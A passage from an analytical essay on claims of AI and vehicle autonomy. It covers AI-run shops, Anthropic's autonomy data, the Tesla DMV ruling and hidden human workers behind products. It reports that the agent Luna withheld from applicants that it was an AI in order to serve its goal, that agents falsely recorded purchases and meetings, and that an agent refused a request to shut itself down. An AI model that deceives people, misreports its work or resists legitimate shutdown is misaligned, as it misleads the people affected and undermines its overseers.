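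Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a much larger test. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a debit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, found contractors, and interviewed and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The shop missed the forecast. It lost $13,000 in about two weeks, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-August that it had still not made a profit.

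By September about $60,000 remained, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Five months' rent, $37,500, would explain nearly all of the $40,000 decline. But the shop also had to pay for wages, stock and the model, so Andon Labs may be covering some costs from other funds, which would make the true loss larger.

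The newest figure is hard to interpret because it has no label. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from 2 December, includes a photograph of the shop's iPad displaying $26,247.21. This could be the remaining cash, which would mean the shop has been losing money faster since September, or total sales, which wouldn't show whether it makes a profit. The same screen shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model than the one that opened the shop. The results since the switch therefore belong to a different system, as they would if a robot's maker retrained its policy halfway through a test.

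The Stockholm café has done no better. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity, internet access and permits for outdoor seating. In roughly its first month, though, the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

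Profit is a poor measure of how well these agents work alone, because a person might also have lost money in the same shop, and Andon Labs did not run a comparable one with a human manager. Its founders also made choices that probably hurt sales. They left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna, and the SFGate reporter had to buy a soda through a telephone handset while a clerk stood at the counter. Each shop is also a single trial, so it can't give a success rate. The individual failures are more informative, particularly those that recur with different models.

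### Memory and scheduling

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Weeks of orders and messages do not fit, so the agent has to write notes and look them up later. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed this limit for the agent Mona's purchases of 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that were not used in any dish on the menu. An agent may repeat an order after the earlier one drops out of the window.

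A larger window would not prevent every such failure. Luna wrote an attendance policy but failed to apply it for months, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy was in its stored notes, but Luna acted on it only after Andon Labs told it to search them. An agent also has to recognise when to check its notes. The compulsory research in the second phase of Project Vend helped with this because the agent had to look up the price every time, whether or not it seemed necessary.

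Scheduling failures are different, because the agent may have all the information and still act too late or overlook a conflict. In April, Luna mismanaged the staff schedule so badly that Andon Market closed for three days. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

An agent's performance seems to depend heavily on how many requests it handles at once. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes a test in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, then bought everything the night before, and the goods only just arrived in time. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the agent was really good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at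 once. The operating conditions in an autonomy claim for such an agent should therefore include how many requests it can handle at once.

### False statements

Many of the agents' false statements look like errors rather than planned deception. The first Project Vend agent told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It reported a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and later told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A year later, Vendo recorded items as bought when it had not ordered them.

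Luna's failure to tell some job applicants that it was an AI is more troubling, because it served the agent's goal. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosing it would make them less likely to take the job. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about its actions in the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The OECD summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence.

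Whether a false record is a mistake or a lie hardly matters to a tester, because an agent that records purchases it never made will overstate its success either way. A-Lab also overstated its success when it misread its X-ray patterns. Bank statements and suppliers' confirmations are much better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own notes.

### Resistance to persuasion

Customers persuaded the first Project Vend agent to grant numerous discounts and give away several items, including a metal cube. One employee pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

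The second-phase agent did better with honest customers but remained easy to fool. An employee claimed, without evidence, that part of the company had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive. The agent accepted this and, after more prompting, announced that a member of staff named Mihir was the actual chief executive, a mistake that a person had to correct. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which American law has banned since 1958, until another employee told them it was illegal.

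The *Wall Street Journal* test was harder because the reporters had no stake in the shop and set out to break it. *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that the agent had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the reporters quickly manipulated it. According to Slashdot, the agent went bankrupt after giving away its entire inventory. Outsiders who want free goods probably test an agent better than colleagues who have grown used to it.

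Vendo's results in 2026 were more encouraging. It refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects, but this is not evidence of progress, since even the first Project Vend agent refused orders for sensitive items while it was giving away stock. Vendo also rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff. This is much better evidence, because false authority had fooled the earlier agent.

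Vendo also refused when a *Fortune* employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Refusing was correct if the employee had no authority over it, but refusing the same request from Andon Labs would have been alarming. A test of persuasion should therefore include legitimate orders to stop, and its rules should state who may give them.

### Who makes the decisions at Andon Market?

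The investor Y Combinator's website describes Andon Labs' businesses as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told *Fortune* that the agents ran them without any human decision-makers. Soon after Andon Market opened, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs showing which decisions people made and which the agent made.

The agent, Luna, answered in its own post, *On Running a Real Business*, that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Its examples from that week included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and changes to the staff schedule, all made without prior approval. It said it refers broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertainty about strategy to "the Board", apparently its overseers at Andon Labs, as it had that week with a broken checkout tool.

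This is a useful description of how the work is divided, but the post doesn't count the referrals or record the Board's replies. It argues instead that what matters is whether Luna owns the outcomes. A human manager who follows a consultant's advice on every decision also owns the outcomes, so ownership cannot show who made the decisions. The post's optimism is another reason for caution, because it reported growing revenue 13 days after the opening, at about the time the shop had lost $13,000 and had to close because of its schedule.

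The dismissal in August is the best-documented decision at the shop. Andon Labs noticed that an employee kept arriving late and asked Luna to find its own policy and reassess the employee. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* quotes the company admitting that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

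Andon Labs nevertheless announced, in a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), that to its knowledge this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Under the definition of an intervention, the prompt, the guidance, the review and the final conversation all count as human help. The review was a sensible protection for the employee, whom Andon Labs formally employs so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. But because of that review, the dismissal is evidence only that the agent recommended firing someone, with help, after months of missing the problem.

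Help from the staff is harder to see. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions, such as when they would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asks him to remove it. He corrects the agent each time he ignores a bad instruction, but a record of the Board's decisions would not include those corrections.

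The SFGate reporter wrote that people have to "rubber stamp" any decision Luna makes, which contradicts Luna's post unless the arrangement changed between April and September. A log could settle this if it listed who proposed each decision, who approved or altered it, and how much money was at stake. Simply counting decisions would overstate the agent's role. If Luna made 40 decisions a day and people made one, Luna would be credited with 98 percent of them, even if the one people made was whether to fire somebody.

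Andon Labs has a commercial reason to publish such a log, because in September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". It has disclosed many embarrassing failures, so Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, is too harsh in seeing no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. But outsiders can't tell from a list of failures how much of the ordinary work the shop's agent does alone.

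### How much autonomy people give agents

Most agents work for somebody who can see what they are doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email.

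In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1 percent of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. This is good evidence that some people leave the agent alone for most of an hour, but very few turns last that long.

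Experienced users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more. New users let it act without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rise from about 5 to 9 percent of turns. If approvals count as interventions, experienced users can interrupt more often but still intervene less overall. For example, in a turn with ten actions, a new user who approves each one intervenes ten times and has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user who approves everything in advance intervenes only when something goes wrong, about once in 11 turns on these figures.

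Experience may be only part of the explanation. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the tool calls in the other sample. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Claude itself classified the calls. When Anthropic's researchers checked by hand, it had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so they treat the estimates as upper bounds. But they could not see what happened after a call, and an employee may review the agent's work before it reaches a customer. The true share could therefore be higher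 or lower than 73 percent.

Newer data from Anthropic cover about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This shows heavy reliance on the agent but not how autonomously it works, because a user could spend those 20 hours approving every step.

### Could agents handle more autonomy than they get?

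Anthropic concluded from the February study that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers three pieces of evidence, which vary in strength.

The weakest evidence of unused ability is a comparison with METR's time horizon, which was nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the two are not directly comparable, because the horizon measures how long a task takes a person and a turn measures how long the agent runs. If an agent finished a five-hour task in 40 minutes, there would be no unused ability.

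Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when it released new models. If ability alone set the limit, each release should have caused a jump. The smooth growth is reasonable evidence that trust, habits or the product itself also matter. Longer turns do not show that the agent would succeed if people left it alone for longer, and a turn can be long because the agent is stuck. In 17 percent of interruptions, the user stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

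The best evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, the models and the product also improved during those months, which could explain both changes even if staff had not been giving the earlier version less autonomy than it could handle. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

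When Claude stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 percent. More permission would remove many of the access requests, but it would not tell the agent which approach the user preferred. When users interrupted, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which the agent apparently needed.

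Researchers could test the inference directly by taking a random sample of real tasks, letting the agent ask questions and receive corrections in half of them, and making it finish the other half alone. If users accepted the results equally often, the help was unnecessary. That seems plausible for routine programming, where the agent can run the code to check it, but much less likely for the kind of work in Epoch AI's test, where no agent produced anything Epoch AI's staff would accept. Andon Market is a small version of the half without help, and the agent there had more freedom than it could use well.

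### Side effects of tests on live systems

Giving an agent real freedom also puts at risk people who never agreed to take part in a test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Such actions can waste a stranger's time or leave a false record that the site's owner has to find and delete, whereas a test on a copied website can at worst ruin the copy.

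In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent of the 998,481 sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. A laboratory that runs thousands of trials on the open web should therefore expect some to have lasting effects, even if the agent nearly always behaves well.

Project Vend shows how testers can limit damage while keeping some realism. In the first phase, the agent's emails went only to Andon Labs, so a mistaken order could not reach a real wholesaler. In the second, the agent could browse real shops but had no means of paying. Testers of web agents can similarly let the agent submit forms only on sites whose owners have agreed, and can use accounts with small spending limits. They should also record what the agent changed outside the task, because an ordinary success rate counts a finished task as a full success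 even if the agent did harm along the way.

For actions that such limits cannot cover, someone has to watch the agent and be ready to stop it. If that person steps in, nobody knows what the agent would have done next, as with safety drivers in car tests. Testers could therefore follow Figure's rule for its home tests and count any trial with an intervention as a failure.

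## What may a seller call autonomous?

A company can test its product carefully and still advertise it in words that the results do not support. Few laws define "autonomous" for robots or software agents, so regulators mostly rely on general rules against misleading customers and investors. The test is how a reasonable person would understand the words, not what the engineers meant. Carmakers face more specific rules, and California has produced the most detailed ruling so far.

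### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and made a formal accusation in July 2022. The accusation, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), lists four items from Tesla's website. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The third was a sentence about a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The fourth described a trip in which the owner would get in and name a destination, or let the car find one in their calendar. The car would then drive there on city streets and freeways, drop the owner at the entrance, park itself and come back when the owner tapped a phone.

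Tesla's cars could not do this unsupervised. They had Level 2 driver support, and Tesla said on the same website that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". Nobody therefore had to test the cars to settle what they could do. Tesla relied on this disclaimer, but the DMV replied that it contradicted the features' names and so "does not cure the violation".

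The DMV has the better argument, because Tesla's disclaimer contradicted the claim that the car drove itself. Every honest autonomy claim needs some small print, since the operating conditions rarely fit into a product name. But if a disclaimer limits a shuttle to one campus in daylight, the seller is still claiming that the shuttle drives itself under those conditions.

Tesla also argued that the DMV had given "implicit approval" by never objecting to "Autopilot", which it had known about since 2014, or "Full Self-Driving Capability", which it had known about since 2016 (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). This is a reasonable complaint about fair warning and might justify a lighter penalty, but it has no bearing on whether buyers were misled. The DMV's long silence probably made things worse for buyers, who were paying between $8,000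 and $15,000 for Full Self-Driving Capability.

The company also argued that the state's rules restricted "constitutionally protected speech that is truthful and nonmisleading". That argument works only if the names were not misleading, which the judge had to decide anyway.

In June 2024 Tesla's lawyers tried to have the case dismissed. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), they argued that the word "capabilities" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves. The judge refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

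A five-day hearing followed in July 2025. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the outcome on 16 December, when the department adopted a judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law. The judge had considered the wording and surveys of how people understood Tesla's marketing. In the decision, quoted in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot did not need their constant attention. Tesla had used this ambiguity to mislead, although the name "Autopilot" was not plainly false. The judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

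Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drove itself. The judge rejected this, as well as the argument about future intentions, which failed because Tesla had written its advertisements in the present tense. The distinction between present and future claims is useful well beyond cars. If a robot maker says it hopes to sell a machine that works alone by next year, buyers can judge that forecast, but they can't if the maker describes the hope as an existing feature.

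### What Tesla changed, and what it still disputes

The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so it kept both licences.

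Tesla had also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and switched Full Self-Driving from an $8,000 purchase to a $99 monthly subscription. Subscribers pay for what the software does that month, whereas people who bought it outright were partly paying for what Tesla promised it would do later.

Four days before the DMV's announcement, Tesla's lawyers completed a complaint challenging the ruling. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the company asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, calling it "deeply flawed". Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars were safe without a person at the wheel.

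Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll Tesla commissioned for the case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Electrek is a harsh critic of Tesla's marketing and does not give the poll's questions, so the exact share is uncertain. Even a much smaller share would matter, because a new owner who misunderstands the name can have a serious crash on the first day, though owners may quickly learn that they have to pay attention.

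The remaining name is still odd, since a car that needs supervision is not fully driving itself. California's DMV accepted it, but Tesla has dropped it in Europe. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla's European websites began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" in the autumn of 2026. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version of the system in April, and said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports the same change in the UK. Tesla therefore sells similar software in the US and Europe under names that suggest very different things.

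### Why buyers have had less success

The California judge declined to order refunds because the case had not established how much money anyone had lost. Buyers have sued in federal court to recover money themselves, mainly over a statement on Tesla's website that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

In 2025 a district judge let thousands of Californian Tesla buyers sue together over a statement about self-driving. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an appeals court reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was true. The case continues, and the drivers have asked a larger panel of the same court to reconsider, according to *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ.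 To Save False Ad Class* (Law360).

The two cases required different proof. The DMV had to show that the advertising was misleading, but buyers who sue as a group must also show that members of the group were exposed to it. Few people can prove which web page they read before buying a car in 2017, and suing alone over $8,000 may cost more than the buyer recovers.

The hardware statement is also hard to test. No test can confirm that a car's hardware is sufficient until somebody has written software that drives it unsupervised. Until then, any failed trial could have been caused by the software. If Tesla achieves unsupervised driving only on newer hardware, that would be strong evidence against the statement, but early buyers may have scrapped their cars by then.

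### Reserving words in advance

California's case took more than four and a half years from investigation to decision. Governments can avoid much of that delay by listing the words that sellers may not use. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers reserve terms for authorised vehicles. A business commits an offence under section 78 if it uses a reserved term to promote or supply any other road vehicle. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* lists the eight terms that the government chose:

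- automated
- automated driving
- autonomous
- autonomous driving
- drive autonomously
- drive itself
- driverless
- self-driving

Under this rule, a court needs to establish only which word the seller used and whether the government had authorised or listed the vehicle as self-driving, so nobody has to commission a survey. Tesla would almost certainly break the rule if it used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to sell a car that was neither authorised nor listed.

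Sellers can avoid listed words by using others, so section 79 of the Act creates a broader offence that covers commercial messages likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself. The government left "robotaxi" and "AI driver" off the list, to be dealt with under that section. Deciding whether "AI driver" confuses people will probably require the same sort of evidence as the Californian case did.

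The government's reasons are partly commercial. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Department for Transport said that overselling driver assistance "undermines trust" in self-driving vehicles too, and so slows the adoption of both. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports strong support for reserving terms among respondents to its consultation. The industry body ITS UK (2025) also agreed, but warned that the reserved terms could cause further confusion because automated vehicles will arrive in stages and with a range of functions.

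That warning has some merit. If the government authorises one car to drive itself only on motorways and another to drive itself across a whole city, "self-driving" is an appropriate word for both under the list, although they offer their owners very different things. A buyer still needs to know the operating conditions. Authorisation also doesn't show how often remote staff help the vehicle, a figure that seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey.

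China acted sooner, after three people died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month, Reuters reported, China's industry ministry met carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" and to call it "combined assisted driving" instead. The ministry issued this as an instruction to the industry, which is much quicker than passing a law but gives outsiders less published detail about how it applies. The limits of a word list were clear immediately. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, had launched its driver assistance in February 2025 as "God's Eye", a name that contains none of the discouraged words but still suggests that the car sees everything.

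| Place | What regulators check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whether an advertisement is untrue or misleading | In force; Tesla sued in February to overturn the decision against it |
| Great Britain | Whether a seller has used one of eight terms for an unauthorised vehicle | Not yet in force; begins on 7 January 2027 |
| China | Whether advertisements for driver assistance use terms such as "autonomous driving" | Applied by the ministry since April 2025 |

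Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) notes that the British list will apply alongside existing consumer law, under which a misleading advertisement can already be illegal. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* says that much of the wider British scheme still depends on further regulations.

A list like the British one might be harder to defend in the United States. It could stop a company from truthfully saying that its car drives itself if the car had no authorisation, and that would make Tesla's free-speech argument much stronger. None of these lists covers laundry robots or software agents.

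### Hidden workers at Nate and Presto

Tesla's customers supervised the car themselves. In other cases the people were out of sight, and American authorities became involved because investors had put money into the companies.

Nate was a shopping app that offered one-tap purchases at any online shop. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that Saniger, whose company had raised more than $40 million, told investors the app's AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases, and claimed automation rates above 90 percent. According to the indictment, the true rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines and Romania entered the orders by hand. An indictment does not prove these allegations.

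If the allegations are right, a customer couldn't tell whether a program or a person had filled in the order form, because the shoes arrived either way. An outsider could have looked for typing mistakes or for delays at busy times, but slow software causes delays too. The reliable evidence was the company's internal record of which orders a person had handled.

Presto Automation's case went further and led to an official order. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors in two ways. For a time it had not disclosed that the speech technology in the restaurants belonged to another company. After it introduced its own version, it claimed that the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, though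 the vast majority of orders needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition.

The restaurant may have benefited, because its own staff no longer had to take the orders, but the work had moved to somebody at another site. A claim that a machine works "without staff" is therefore ambiguous until the seller says whose staff. Weave's laundry robots also depend on remote specialists, but Weave publishes the share of time those specialists spend in control.

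Both cases rested on securities law, which protects investors. A diner who received the right burger would have had little reason to complain. A company that hides its workers but raises no outside money is less likely to attract this kind of investigation, though general consumer law may still apply.

### The conflicting accounts of Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. It collapsed in May 2025. According to posts that spread widely online soon afterwards, Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

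Former engineers gave a different account to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. They said the company did employ many human developers to build customers' apps, but a separate, smaller team had built real AI tools. By their account, nobody was impersonating a chatbot. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that the company exaggerated how much of its work AI did.

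The accounts agree that people wrote a lot of the code, but disagree about whether the company passed them off as software. Customers who knew that developers were working on their apps were not deceived about that, even if the advertising exaggerated the AI's importance. Builder.ai's collapse does not settle the question, because the company had also drastically cut its reported sales figures, and a company can overstate its income whether or not its AI works. The evidence for the deception is poor, although the 700 engineers are often cited as an example of fake AI.

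### Agent washing

In June 2025 the market research company Gartner popularised the term "agent washing" for renaming existing products, such as chatbots, assistants and programs that repeat fixed office routines, as agents without giving them substantial new abilities. This is a milder charge than secretly relying on workers in another country. A customer who buys such a product expecting it to plan and carry out work alone still has to do the planning.

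Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors of such products were genuine. Journalists and rival vendors have often repeated the number, but it is hard to use because Gartner's announcement did not include a list of the 130, a test that vendors had to pass, or an exact total. The genuine share would be about 6.5 percent if there were 2,000 vendors and 1.3 percent if there were 10,000. Gartner also sells advice to companies choosing between vendors, so it benefits if the choice seems difficult.

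The estimate is also old for this field. Agents now pass far more of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index than they did in 2025, and a vendor can turn a weak assistant into a capable agent by connecting it to a newer model. Some products that failed Gartner's unpublished test in mid-2025 would probably pass it now.

The underlying complaint is still fair, but it is hard to prove because the same product can be an agent under OpenAI's definition and an assistant under Anthropic's, or the reverse. A buyer would do better to ignore the label and ask for the product's success rate on a few dozen of the buyer's own tasks, and the number of human approvals and corrections it needed.

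### A threshold, a degree or a goal

Some people would reserve "autonomous" for machines that work without supervision. The Dutch regulators' statement and the British list both reflect this view. Its main advantage is that it matches how ordinary people understand the word. A driver who believes the car is autonomous may look away from the road, whatever level a technical standard assigns to the car.

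Taken literally, though, the rule could exclude nearly everything. Waymo's cars carry passengers with no driver, but they still send questions to remote staff. If a single answer disqualified them, sellers would have no word for the large difference between these cars and ones that need someone at the wheel. People who treat autonomy as a matter of degree can describe that difference. They can also give credit to a laundry robot that works alone 92 percent of the time, which would fail a strict test but is valuable to a laundry.

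Advertisements tend to drop the degree of autonomy. In a headline, "92 percent autonomous" becomes "autonomous", and the unit is lost too, so a reader cannot tell whether the other 8 percent refers to minutes or loads of washing.

Engineers have a third use of the word, for what a system is designed to do, as in Feng and colleagues' definition for software agents. This use makes sense for the definition's purpose, which is to help developers decide how much freedom to give an agent. In an advertisement, it would let sellers claim autonomy that their products don't have. Tesla's disputed sentence also began with what the system "is designed to be able to" do, and it could be true of the design even if no car on the road could make the trip.

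Sellers can use the word in all of these senses if they make clear which one they mean. A seller can fairly call a machine autonomous without qualification if nobody supervises it within its stated operating conditions and the seller discloses any remote advice. If a product falls short of this, the seller should put a number and a unit beside the word. Sellers should describe design goals in the future tense.

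### What the proposed remedies would have revealed

Critics of inflated claims have suggested several remedies. One is to make sellers publish how often people intervene. Another is a standard label, such as a line of text in robot videos, most of which lack one. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

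To get a certificate, the developer gives that body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body runs private tests and issues the certificate if the agent's behaviour matches. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The certificate applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. The developer has to renew it if any of these changes, although a small update could get a quicker review.

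| Case | Published interventions | Standard label | Autonomy certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | How often drivers took over, but not the constant watching | "Driver support", in plain conflict with the name | Probably "collaborator", since the driver can take over at any time |
| Nate, if the allegations are true | Nearly every purchase | Only what the founder chose to declare | Possibly nothing |
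| Presto | The vast majority of orders | Remote workers, if the label had to mention them | Possibly nothing |
| Builder.ai | Hours of human work on each app | Whether people or software wrote the code | Little, because customers bought finished apps |

The certificates work badly for Nate and Presto because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and base the level on how involved that person is. Nate's customer tapped once and then waited, so the app would have appeared to belong at the most autonomous level, where the user only observes. The workers who allegedly typed in the orders did not count as users. An assessor would have found them only by running the app where Nate's staff could not reach it. This is possible because the proposal requires a private copy for testing, but the assessor would have to insist on cutting the connection, as a visitor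 would with a robot.

Another mismatch is that a certificate is meant to protect against dangerous agents, by guaranteeing that an agent acts no more independently than its developer says. Buyers who suspect an inflated claim need a guarantee that the agent acts at least that independently. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation comes closer to providing one, because it finds the least help with which an agent can reach a pass mark. The one change it would need is to count help from the seller's staff and contractors as well as from the user.

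Labels would have worked best against Tesla, where both sides agreed on the facts and only the wording was wrong. They do little to stop a seller who is prepared to lie, but a mandatory label makes the lie easier to punish, because a seller who ticks "no remote workers" can't later say that everyone understood the claim as an ambition.

Publishing records of human intervention would have revealed the most in the cases with hidden workers. A company that pays people to step in usually has these records already. The figures need an outside audit, because a founder willing to invent an automation rate could also invent an intervention count. They also need a common unit, such as minutes of human work per trip, order or load.

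If every intervention makes the product look worse, companies may discourage their staff from stepping in, and a remote worker may hesitate before stopping a robot that is about to break something. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish accidents and failed tasks alongside interventions. A company that cut human help too far would then have to report more accidents and failures.
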